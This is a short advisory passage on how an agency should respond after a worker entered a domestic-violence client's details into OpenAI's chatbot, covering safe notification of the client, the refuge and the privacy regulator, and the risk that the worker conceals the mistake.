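The agency should tell Dana about the mistake the same day, through a channel she has already said is safe, because a letter or text message could reach her husband first. It should tell her what the worker entered, that OpenAI received it and whether there is any sign it went further. She can then help decide what to change, since she knows her husband better than the agency does. The refuge needs to know as well, and the law may require a report to the privacy regulator. The agency doesn't have to wait for OpenAI's reply before giving any of these warnings.

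All of this depends on the worker reporting the mistake. If she does so within an hour, Dana has two days to change her plans. But the worker may delete the chat and tell nobody if she expects to lose her job over it.
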